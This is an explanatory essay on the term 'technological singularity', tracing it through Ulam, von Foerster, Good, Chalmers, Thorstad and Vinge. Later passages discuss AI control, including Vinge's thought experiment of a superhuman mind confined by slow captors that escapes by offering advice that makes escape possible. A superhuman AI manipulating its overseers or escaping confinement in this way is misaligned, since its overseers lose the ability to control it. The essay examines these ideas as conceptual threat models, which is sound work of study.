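# Post-singularity civilisation and the origins of the technological singularity

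## What do "singularity" and "post-singularity civilisation" mean?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which minds greater than human ones take over invention and the models people use to make sense of human affairs stop working. A post-singularity civilisation is whatever society exists after that point. Its members might be machines, altered humans, ordinary humans living alongside either, or conceivably one very large mind. Both the singularity and the civilisation that would follow it are conjectures. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, named the idea and developed most of its present form in the 1980s and early 1990s, after earlier remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to many more readers in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

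People use the word "singularity" to mean different things. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists a point at which technology radically transforms society, a point at which artificial intelligence outpaces human intelligence, and "the transition to posthumanity". Any of these could happen without the others. Some of the confusion predates the futurists, since mathematicians and physicists were already using the word in different ways.

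### The mathematical meaning

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or lacks a property such as a definite slope. As x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the value of 1/x grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value. The famous singularities involve infinity, as this one does, but others do not. A V-shaped graph has a finite height at its tip but no definite slope there, and a missing slope (or derivative) is enough to meet the Wiktionary definition that *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces.

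Futurists have mostly had in mind growth that would reach infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the standard argument for one and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because designing the next generation takes two years of work, and that artificial minds running on those computers take over the design work. The first doubling still takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on.

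The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. Each term covers half of the distance left to 4, so the total approaches four years but never passes it, even though the number of doublings has no limit. After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed and speed has multiplied by 2ⁿ. Speed at time *t* is therefore 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting value, which is 1/x again in a different position, and the formula divides by zero at year 4. The twentieth doubling, which brings speed to about a million times its starting value, comes roughly two minutes before then.

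Ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same two years, never does this.

| Years elapsed | Every doubling takes 2 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | no value |

Steady exponential growth that produces a millionfold increase in forty years would reach a 61-digit number after four hundred years, but it would never become infinite.

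Chalmers extends the faster case by supposing that each generation of machines is also only 10% more intelligent than the one before. Intelligence then also passes every finite level before year 4, because infinitely many generations fit into that time. He concedes that this is physically impossible, because finite energy alone would prevent it. He still thinks the argument gives a reason to expect speed and intelligence to climb towards the physical limits, which probably lie far above human levels.

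That conclusion assumes that the hundredth doubling takes no more work than the first. If each doubling instead needed twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, every doubling would take two years, and growth would be steady, as in the table's middle column. When a reader calculated from a doubling time of eighteen months that the curve would go vertical in March 2004, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* that the passage was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that the countdown would start only once there were AI researchers equal to human ones.

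Much writing about the singularity switches from steady exponential growth to runaway growth without saying so. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, based an objection to the singularity on this in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. A steady exponential drawn on ordinary graph paper looks almost flat for most of its length, then rises steeply just before the right-hand edge. Extending the graph by a decade flattens that rise and produces a new one at the new edge. Someone drawing the graph in 1800 would have seen the steep rise at 1800. Kelly concludes that the singularity is always near and is therefore meaningless.

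Kelly is right about exponentials, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agrees that such a curve looks the same everywhere. But Kurzweil replies that the consequences of growth change along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared; ten years later the same doubling, from 10 million to 20 million, mattered to almost everyone. This is a fair reply, but it makes the special point depend on society rather than on the curve, so nobody can read its date off the graph. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to the halving case, where the curve itself determines the date. The function 4/(4 − *t*) goes to infinity at year 4, wherever the graph is cut off.

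### The physical meaning, and the horizon around it

Brand (1999) explains in *The Singularity* that when a large enough star dies, it collapses into a black hole, whose gravity is too strong for light to escape. The singularity is the point at the black hole's centre where, in theory, matter becomes infinitely dense. Citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, Brand writes that scientific laws and the ability to predict break down there. The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity from within which no light or other signal can reach anyone outside.

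The horizon and the singularity are very different obstacles to knowing what happens inside a black hole. Nothing is infinite at the horizon, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, still works there and for some distance inside. An outsider can therefore use the theory to work out what happens just behind the horizon, even without being able to see it. At the singularity the theory breaks down, and being able to see inside would not fix that.

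Writers on the future often say "singularity" when they are describing a black hole's event horizon. Vinge himself did so in 1983, in a short piece for *Omni* magazine that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. He compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, but his point was that nobody could see into it. Brand begins with Hawking's point that laws break down at a singularity, but a few paragraphs later describes people treating the coming decades as unknowable because they lie past an "imagined event horizon". The Technium essay goes further and defines the singularity as the threshold beyond which no information can escape, which is the definition of an event horizon.

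Kurzweil is the most explicit of them that his metaphor is the event horizon and that infinity is beside the point. Physicists can work out what conditions are like behind a horizon even though they cannot see past it, and he argues that people can likewise make meaningful statements about the world after the singularity, even if doing so is difficult. His position is coherent, but it would be easier to follow if it used a term other than "singularity".

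In a comment reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon always belongs to an observer. On his view, there would be no single date for it, since different people would meet it at different times and places, and it would recede as they approached. He thought technical civilisation was already beyond most people's understanding.

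An older scientific usage differs from both. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible nudge determines which of two valleys it falls into. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls his examples, including a spark that sets a forest on fire. Prediction also fails here, but only because the rock can't be measured precisely enough. The physical laws still hold, and both possible outcomes are known. A future like that would be uncertain but open to influence, which is why Transpolitica urges people to act early.

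### What Vinge had in mind

Vinge (2005) explained his choice of word in the slides of his lecture *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He wanted the mathematical sense of a loss of some regularity, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and the physical sense of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. His best-known essay, from 1993, likewise describes a point where people must discard their models. His singularity is therefore a failure of models, closer to the centre of the black hole than to its rim, though without the infinite density. The V-shaped graph is a better mathematical picture of it than 4/(4 − *t*), because a rule that worked well on one side of the tip gives wrong answers on the other, while every quantity stays finite.

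This commits Vinge to less than many of his readers supposed. In a debate on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement, he reduced his idea to two points (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He insisted that this leaves the form of the world afterwards entirely open. The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised a discussion of Vinge's views, was exasperated. As far as he could tell, Vinge now meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and his striking opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept.

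Hanson had a point. The two-sentence version is hard to refute partly because it contains so little, and "less understandable" is a much weaker claim than "unknowable". But it does explain why the term "post-singularity civilisation" specifies only when a society exists and roughly what brought it about, not who lives there, how they live or whether any humans are among them.

### Three claims under one word

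In the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a way out of the muddle. Authors were using "the singularity", he observed, for at least three distinct things, and he gave each a name. In the text that More and Vita-More reprint they are:

- Superintelligence: "The creation of superhuman artificial intelligence."
- Verticality: "A point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great."
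- Unpredictability: a point in time "beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Verticality requires extremely high but not infinite speed, which steady exponential growth could eventually reach. Superintelligence covers only artificial minds, whereas Vinge also allowed for humans with improved brains or intimate links to computers. In lower case, "a superintelligence" is a mind that far surpasses human ones in nearly every intellectual task. Unpredictability, as Bostrom stressed, is a very strong claim. It means that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, not just that they know little about it.

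It seemed to Bostrom that Vinge believed all three, but they need not occur together. Superhuman minds might arrive without Verticality. Vinge describes a "soft takeoff", a transition so gradual that people might argue over when it began and ended, as well as a "hard" one that could take less than a hundred hours. Rapid progress might also come without superhuman minds. Bostrom's example is mature nanotechnology, the ability to build objects molecule by molecule. It would make progress very fast by present standards, but he would not have called that a singularity. Humans would still have to solve the design problems, and he expected several years to pass before factories using the technology made most things.

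Bostrom was bothered by a case he considered a real possibility, in which Superintelligence and Verticality both prove true but Unpredictability proves false. One could then say either that no singularity had occurred, or that one had and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom rightly called the question purely verbal, but people who answer it differently will misunderstand each other unless they say which meaning they are using. He regretted that some people had built Unpredictability into the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking about what might come afterwards.

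His three names help clarify what other authors claim. Kurzweil's 2005 definition, as Danaylov quotes it, describes a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. That is chiefly Verticality, applied to a period rather than a point, and it doesn't rule out prediction. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of the word, ever-faster change with unpredictable results, from a very strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a middle sense, the intelligence explosion that Good described, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again. This is a route to Superintelligence, and Chalmers separates it from an explosion in speed, since either could occur without the other. A more recent philosophical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines such a hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a specified quantity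 will accelerate and that this acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. This definition doesn't include unpredictability, so someone could accept it and still forecast in detail what society will be like after the discontinuity.

### Posthuman, post-scarcity, post-AGI

Related terms such as "posthuman" and "post-scarcity" are often used in place of "post-singularity", but they mean different things. "Posthuman" describes a being that has changed so much from its human starting point that "human" no longer fits. Bostrom separates this idea from "post-singularity" when he writes of posthumans governing the post-singularity world, where ordinary humans might live too. "Post-scarcity" describes an economy in which goods cost so little to make that hardly anyone need go without. Cheap energy and molecular manufacturing might create such an economy without any superhuman mind,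 and a singularity might fail to create one for humans.

"Post-AGI" describes the time after artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people across nearly all mental work. On Chalmers's scale, "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If progress stopped at "AI", the world would be post-AGI and might be very strange to live in, but no mind in it would exceed the human range.

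## Who spoke of a singularity in human history before Vinge?

### A conversation Ulam remembered

The earliest use of "singularity" in this sense that later writers have traced is in a memoir of John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

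That sentence is the only evidence. Ulam doesn't date the conversation or say which speaker used the word, and he puts no quotation marks around it, although he quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before. He had already used the same sentence in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, which survives in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). But the sentence is a recollection, and the phrase may be Ulam's own.

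In the sentence before it, von Neumann feared that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Neither sentence mentions thinking machines, even though von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of computing and automata. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, noticed this too. He took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress, without the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential. Vinge thought that normal progress alone would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

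Mathematicians give "essential singularity" an exact meaning, which both men knew. The singularity of 1/x at zero is too mild to qualify, but e^(1/x) has an essential singularity there. At x = 0.1 the function is about 22,000 and at x = 0.05 about 485 million, but at x = −0.1 it is 0.000045 and shrinking towards zero. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero within any distance of the singularity, however small, so no trend leads up to that point.

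If Ulam meant the term in its strict mathematical sense, he was describing a history in which the events leading up to the turning point give no hint of what happens there. He did use mathematical language readily. A page later he compares von Neumann's political forecasting to "a sort of analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Still, by "essential" he may have meant only "fundamental", and one adjective in an obituary is too little evidence to credit him with a theory of the future.

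### A population heading for infinity

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Their formula for human population growth had a singularity on that date. They calculated that the population would approach infinity then if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

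The usual models of population start from the growth rate per head. If that rate stays constant, the population grows exponentially. If crowding lowers it, as with fruit flies in a milk bottle, the population levels off. Von Foerster's group proposed that humans do the opposite. As SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains, they reasoned that people communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population solves its problems better and grows faster still. In symbols, the growth rate per head is a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to fit to the data. The solution is

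N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which the formula divides by zero. When k is 1, this has the same form as the function 4/(4 − *t*) for computers that design their own successors, and for the same reason: every doubling of the population also doubles the rate at which it grows.

The group fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

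N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. The growth rate implied at any moment is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining.

| Start of year | Years left | Population from the formula | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 billion | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 32.87 | 5.64 billion | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 14% |
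| 2026 | 0.87 | 205 billion | 114% |

The real population was roughly 3 billion in 1960. In 2026 it was about 8.3 billion, according to the Slovenian outlet 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, so the formula was too high by a factor of about 25. The fit allowed the date t₀ to vary by 5.5 years either way. Even with t₀ at its latest value, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives almost 29 billion people at the start of 2026.

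13 November 2026 passed quietly. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Researchers marked the day in Vienna with a "Doomsday Conference". According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), many of them were thinking about artificial intelligence.

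Some demographers dismissed the formula immediately. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn expected the forecast to be proved unreliable in record time. Others objected that no population could double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, as the formula requires from about May 2025 onwards. The nine-month objection proves that the curve had to fail eventually, but Dorn was wrong about how soon. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and the mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date.

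The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the start of the formula's problems to about 1993. The two accounts are compatible because the real population was about 7% above the curve in 1960 and could stay above it for some time after growing more slowly than the formula predicted. By the early 1990s the formula required growth of 3% a year, the real rate was well below that, and the curve overtook the real population.

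More people had meant more cooperation and better technology, which had meant more food and longer lives, which had meant more people. The last link in this loop broke because people chose to have fewer children, even though food production kept up, as von Foerster had said it would. Cohen told *Popular Science* that population growth reached its highest rate ever in the early 1960s, which was also when von Foerster's picture stopped being correct. The two thousand years of data that fitted the curve contained no sign of this change.

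In his defence, von Foerster had only said what would happen *if* growth continued as before, and he wanted it to stop. His group suggested that a "peoplo-stat", a social version of a thermostat, should hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any such device. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) places the article within cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, where von Foerster was a leading figure. On that reading, the prediction of an infinite population was an argument for regulation. MacEachern admits, though, that the intention behind the article is hard to recover; von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and always kept up that role in public.

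### Good's last invention

A machine that could do research would repair the broken link, because its owners could make more of them without anyone having to raise a child. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, published the argument for such a runaway in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vinge quotes its central passage, which runs as follows:

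1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

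By definition the machine designs better than humans do, but it doesn't immediately follow that it can design something better than itself. The missing premise is presumably that humans designed the first such machine. If a better designer makes a better product, then the machine can improve on the best thing humans have made, which is itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

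That gives a sequence in which every machine is better than the one before, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the improvements might shrink. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving, the total improvement is only about 21% even after infinitely many generations. If every generation gains a steady 10%, twenty-five of them multiply ability more than tenfold. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't address whether the gains would shrink or hold steady.

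Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to the last step of his argument, the conclusion that humans need invent nothing more. An uncooperative machine could still set off the explosion, but humans would then badly need a means of control and might be unable to invent one. Good also relies on the machine to explain how to control it, so the safeguard depends on the machine's own good behaviour. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

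### What the explosion needs

David Chalmers restructured the argument in 2010 so that critics could see which claims to dispute. His scale runs from AI (average human ability) through AI+ to AI++ (far beyond any human). He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each claim holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a decision to stop, or a lack of interest in continuing.

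He offers two main arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that people will build AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Writing software is an extendible method, but having children isn't, because parents who become better at conceiving don't have more intelligent children.

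The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, where Chalmers states an assumption that Good left out. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer who is 10% more intelligent can always make a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, the gains never shrink. Chalmers thinks the gains might even be more than proportionate, since a modest difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person meant the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example is vivid but weak, because Turing was working when the field was nearly empty, and a second Turing today would have to find something that the first and all his successors had missed.

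Chalmers considered a lack of motivation the most serious of the possible obstacles to a singularity. The population growth that von Foerster projected failed to happen for this reason, because people could have kept having large families but chose not to.

David Thorstad challenges the growth assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that an extended period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. One is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects growth to run into physical limits on energy and component size, and into bottlenecks, since a process can go no faster than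 its slowest indispensable part. Finally, he doubts that intelligence increases in proportion to computing power. In fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance.

The figure for researchers is less of a problem for the explosion than it sounds. Chips doubled in density about twenty times over those four decades, so if the work grew 18-fold, each doubling took only about 16% more work than the last. If machines do the research, and each doubling also doubles how much of it they can do, the work would have to double each time, rather than grow by 16%, to cancel the speed-up. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, as long as the number of minds looking for them grows faster than the difficulty.

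Thorstad's last objection challenges the assumption in that reply, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily run a mind twice as good. Someone defending an intelligence explosion can answer that twice the computing power at least runs twice as many copies of the same mind. That helps, but only up to a point. A thousand researchers don't finish a project a thousand times faster than one, and some of their experiments can't be sped up. Even if machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the whole project would go only ten times faster if the remaining tenth continued at its old pace.

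The dispute depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, chiefly how much harder each improvement becomes and how much of the work will be hard to speed up. Thorstad concludes only that the growth assumptions lack support, not that they are false, and minds far greater than human ones could still arrive slowly if he is right. His demand for evidence looks reasonable after von Foerster's model of runaway population growth. The model fitted two millennia of records, but the runaway growth ended within a decade or so of its publication.

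### Three feedback loops

Good wrote of machines designing machines as though this were a single activity. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought divided it into parts in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

- In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training methods and data behind their successors, which run on the same chips.
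- In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, so that the same spending buys more computing power.
- In the chip production loop, they and the robots they direct build more factories, which make more chips.

The loops run at very different speeds. New software can be in use almost at once, while a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. An explosion driven by software alone could therefore start the most abruptly, and inside a single company. One that drew on all three loops would start more gradually and involve many firms and countries, but Davidson and his co-authors think it could eventually become very fast too. They estimate that all three loops together could raise effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

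This partly answers Thorstad on bottlenecks. If software research stalls for lack of chips on which to run experiments, the slower loops can supply more of them, and growth resumes at the pace of those loops. But factories need ore, electricity and permission to build, which Good's clever designer can't produce by thought alone. The estimate of 20 to 30 orders of magnitude is also only of how much growth is possible, not whether it will happen.

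The chip production loop is the most similar of the three to von Foerster's model. The number of factories grows faster as it increases, as the number of people does in his model.

### Did any of them call the future unknowable?

By the 1980s, Vinge could have drawn on all of these ideas except the later work on Good's argument. It is less clear whether he also took from earlier writers the claim that nobody can foresee what follows a singularity.

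Von Foerster's group predicted a doomsday but never suggested that something incomprehensible lay beyond it. They boasted that Charlemagne could have calculated the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also said that everyone would be "squeezed to death". Their formula is undefined on doomsday, which they treated as a reason to change course beforehand. For fun, they extended the curve backwards and found that it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago.

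Ulam's sentence comes closer. He wrote that human affairs as people know them could not continue, which means that something will end but leaves open whether anyone can work out what will replace it. The remark would be a claim about prediction only if "essential" had its strict mathematical meaning, and Ulam gives no sign that he intended that. The remark about different things occupying the human mind is also suggestive, but it is still about human minds.

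Good is the hardest case to judge. In the conclusion of his paper, he reportedly describes the coming transformation of society as unimaginable. If so, he at least expressed the idea, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He reasons from the ability to design machines to the growth of that ability, and his reasoning would hold even if people could picture the result perfectly well. In his proviso, he even assumes that they will still be able to ask the machine a question and understand the reply. Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had failed to pursue "its most disturbing consequences".

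## What did Vinge claim?

### The story nobody could write

Vinge came to those consequences through the problem of writing a character more intelligent than its author. His first attempt at science fiction was about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence. According to a blog essay, *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), his younger sister persuaded him to write about a chimpanzee with the same advantage instead. That story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966 and was his first to be published. When he later tried to sell the story about the human, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

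The essay cites no source for the note, so the note's wording is second-hand. The essay also infers from it that people could not comprehend a society of such minds either, which is more than Campbell wrote. He was talking about a story, which usually has to show its characters thinking. A writer can portray a faster mind by spending a week on an answer that the character gives at once, but cannot write an answer they would never have thought of, however long they had. Describing a greater mind from the outside is easier, and biographers write about Newton without being able to do what he did.

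Vinge repeatedly wrote about enhanced minds. In his novel *Grimm's World* (1969) and his novella "True Names" (1981), characters with such minds take over their worlds or threaten to. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote in an afterword to "True Names" that he expected machines to take over intellectual work soon, including programming. He also warned of the danger in systems that turn people's spoken wishes straight into reality.

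Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Minsky was there too, along with the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. When Wired (2012) interviewed him, Vinge recalled saying that human-level AI would shake the world, but that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said this was because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. These are all Vinge's own recollections. The dictionary records no printed use before his *Omni* column of January 1983, which Vinge calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

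Most of the quoted passages from that column are about writing. Vinge thought the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, writers who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His next novel, *The Peace War* (1984), is set after a catastrophe.

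Its sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), does not depict the singularity. The characters have used "bobbles", fields inside which no time passes, to skip ahead in time. Everyone who comes out after about 2250 finds the cities empty and in ruins. The characters disagree about what happened. Two of them, both astronauts, suspect that humanity became ultra-intelligent and left for somewhere better suited to its interests, but Vinge never confirms this. Before the disappearance, one group of slightly enhanced humans learns to distil antimatter from the sun and to build a time machine. Two years later, a slightly more intelligent group finds both projects boring. The reader can broadly follow the engineering, but not why anyone would lose interest in it.

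In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of physics so that the galaxy is divided into zones that allow different levels of intelligence. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, machines never become much more intelligent than people, and nothing travels faster than light. Further out, far more intelligent machines and faster-than-light travel become possible, and godlike minds live at the edge. Vinge later explained that in his Slow Zone stories technical progress runs out after a few hundred years, and people look back on the late twentieth century as an "era of failed dreams".

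In a later version of his 1993 essay, Vinge admitted that science fiction writers have tricks for denying superhuman machines or keeping them away from the plot. A writer's trouble picturing the future is weak evidence about the future itself, but the essay also gives reasons that don't depend on it.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center held with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which it might happen:

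- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between computers and their users might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The number of routes gave Vinge another reason for confidence. If four independent routes each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. But he also says that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 51%.

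Vinge's evidence on hardware included a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority of attendees thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

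If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap takes fifteen years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes fifty. Even if the most pessimistic figure were right, continued doubling would only delay the singularity. But Vinge thought the doubling might stop in that case, because designing better hardware would become too complex for people and they would have no machines clever enough to take over.

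Vinge argued that greater minds would speed up progress because they could test ideas faster. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works through the survival and death of living creatures. A species evolves thicker fur, for example, when the animals with thin fur freeze. A human who expects a cold winter can imagine the cold and make a coat before anyone dies. Vinge thought such mental "what if's" let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He thought machines that ran the same sort of simulation at much higher speed would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the animals.

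The comparison is a good reason to expect one large jump in speed. But imagining a coat works only because people already know what cold does to them. Simulating something that nobody understands gives wrong answers however fast the simulation runs, and the missing knowledge has to come from observation, which faster simulation doesn't speed up. The comparison also doesn't imply a runaway, for which Vinge needed Good's feedback too. He added it in one sentence, writing that he saw no reason why progress would not include still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

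Vinge expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to researchers who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. He could only compare what would follow a month or two later, or even a day or two, to the rise of humankind. He was more specific about the warning signs. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work until the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. This had taken decades when he began writing, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he conceded that his own imagination might just be fading with age.

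### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge's best-known distinction comes up in an argument about confining superhuman machines. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed that people could keep such machines confined and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Five years of planning by the prisoner would last about two and a half minutes for the captors. The prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also made escape possible.

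The captors' slowness would also hinder the prisoner. If one of them took ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner would wait almost four months. But Vinge's argument depends only on the captors eventually acting on something the prisoner tells them. Captors who ignored all advice would be safer, but they would have little reason to keep the prisoner.

The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people competing would prefer the dangerous kind.

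Vinge called the prisoner's advantage "weak superhumanity", the advantage of a humanlike mind that simply runs faster. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, it would experience three weeks as more than fifty thousand years. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different and greater kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to say what that would be like, so he asked whether a dog whose mind ran enormously fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of being a dog. He suggested that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

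The example shows that a mind's speed is separate from its kind. It is less clear that the example applies to a fast human mind, because a thousand years of human living has produced new insight with little or no change in the brain. People write down what they learn and build on it, which dogs cannot do. A weakly superhuman mind might therefore work out how to do the rewiring, given enough of its own time. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. He thought the best guesses about the post-singularity world would come from thinking about the strong kind, whose members might copy and merge parts of themselves.

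### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He expected work towards it to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He cited the law against machines that imitate the human mind in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* as the sort of ban that works only in fiction.

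The argument from competition has a gap. It explains why everyone wants the *next* advance, which would put them ahead, but not why anyone would want the last one if it ends the human era for the winner too. The argument works better when combined with Vinge's remark about researchers adjusting parameters. If nobody can tell which advance is the last, each looks like another ordinary advantage, and the competitors end the human era without any of them choosing to. On that reading, a reliable way to tell how close the last advance was would weaken the case for inevitability.

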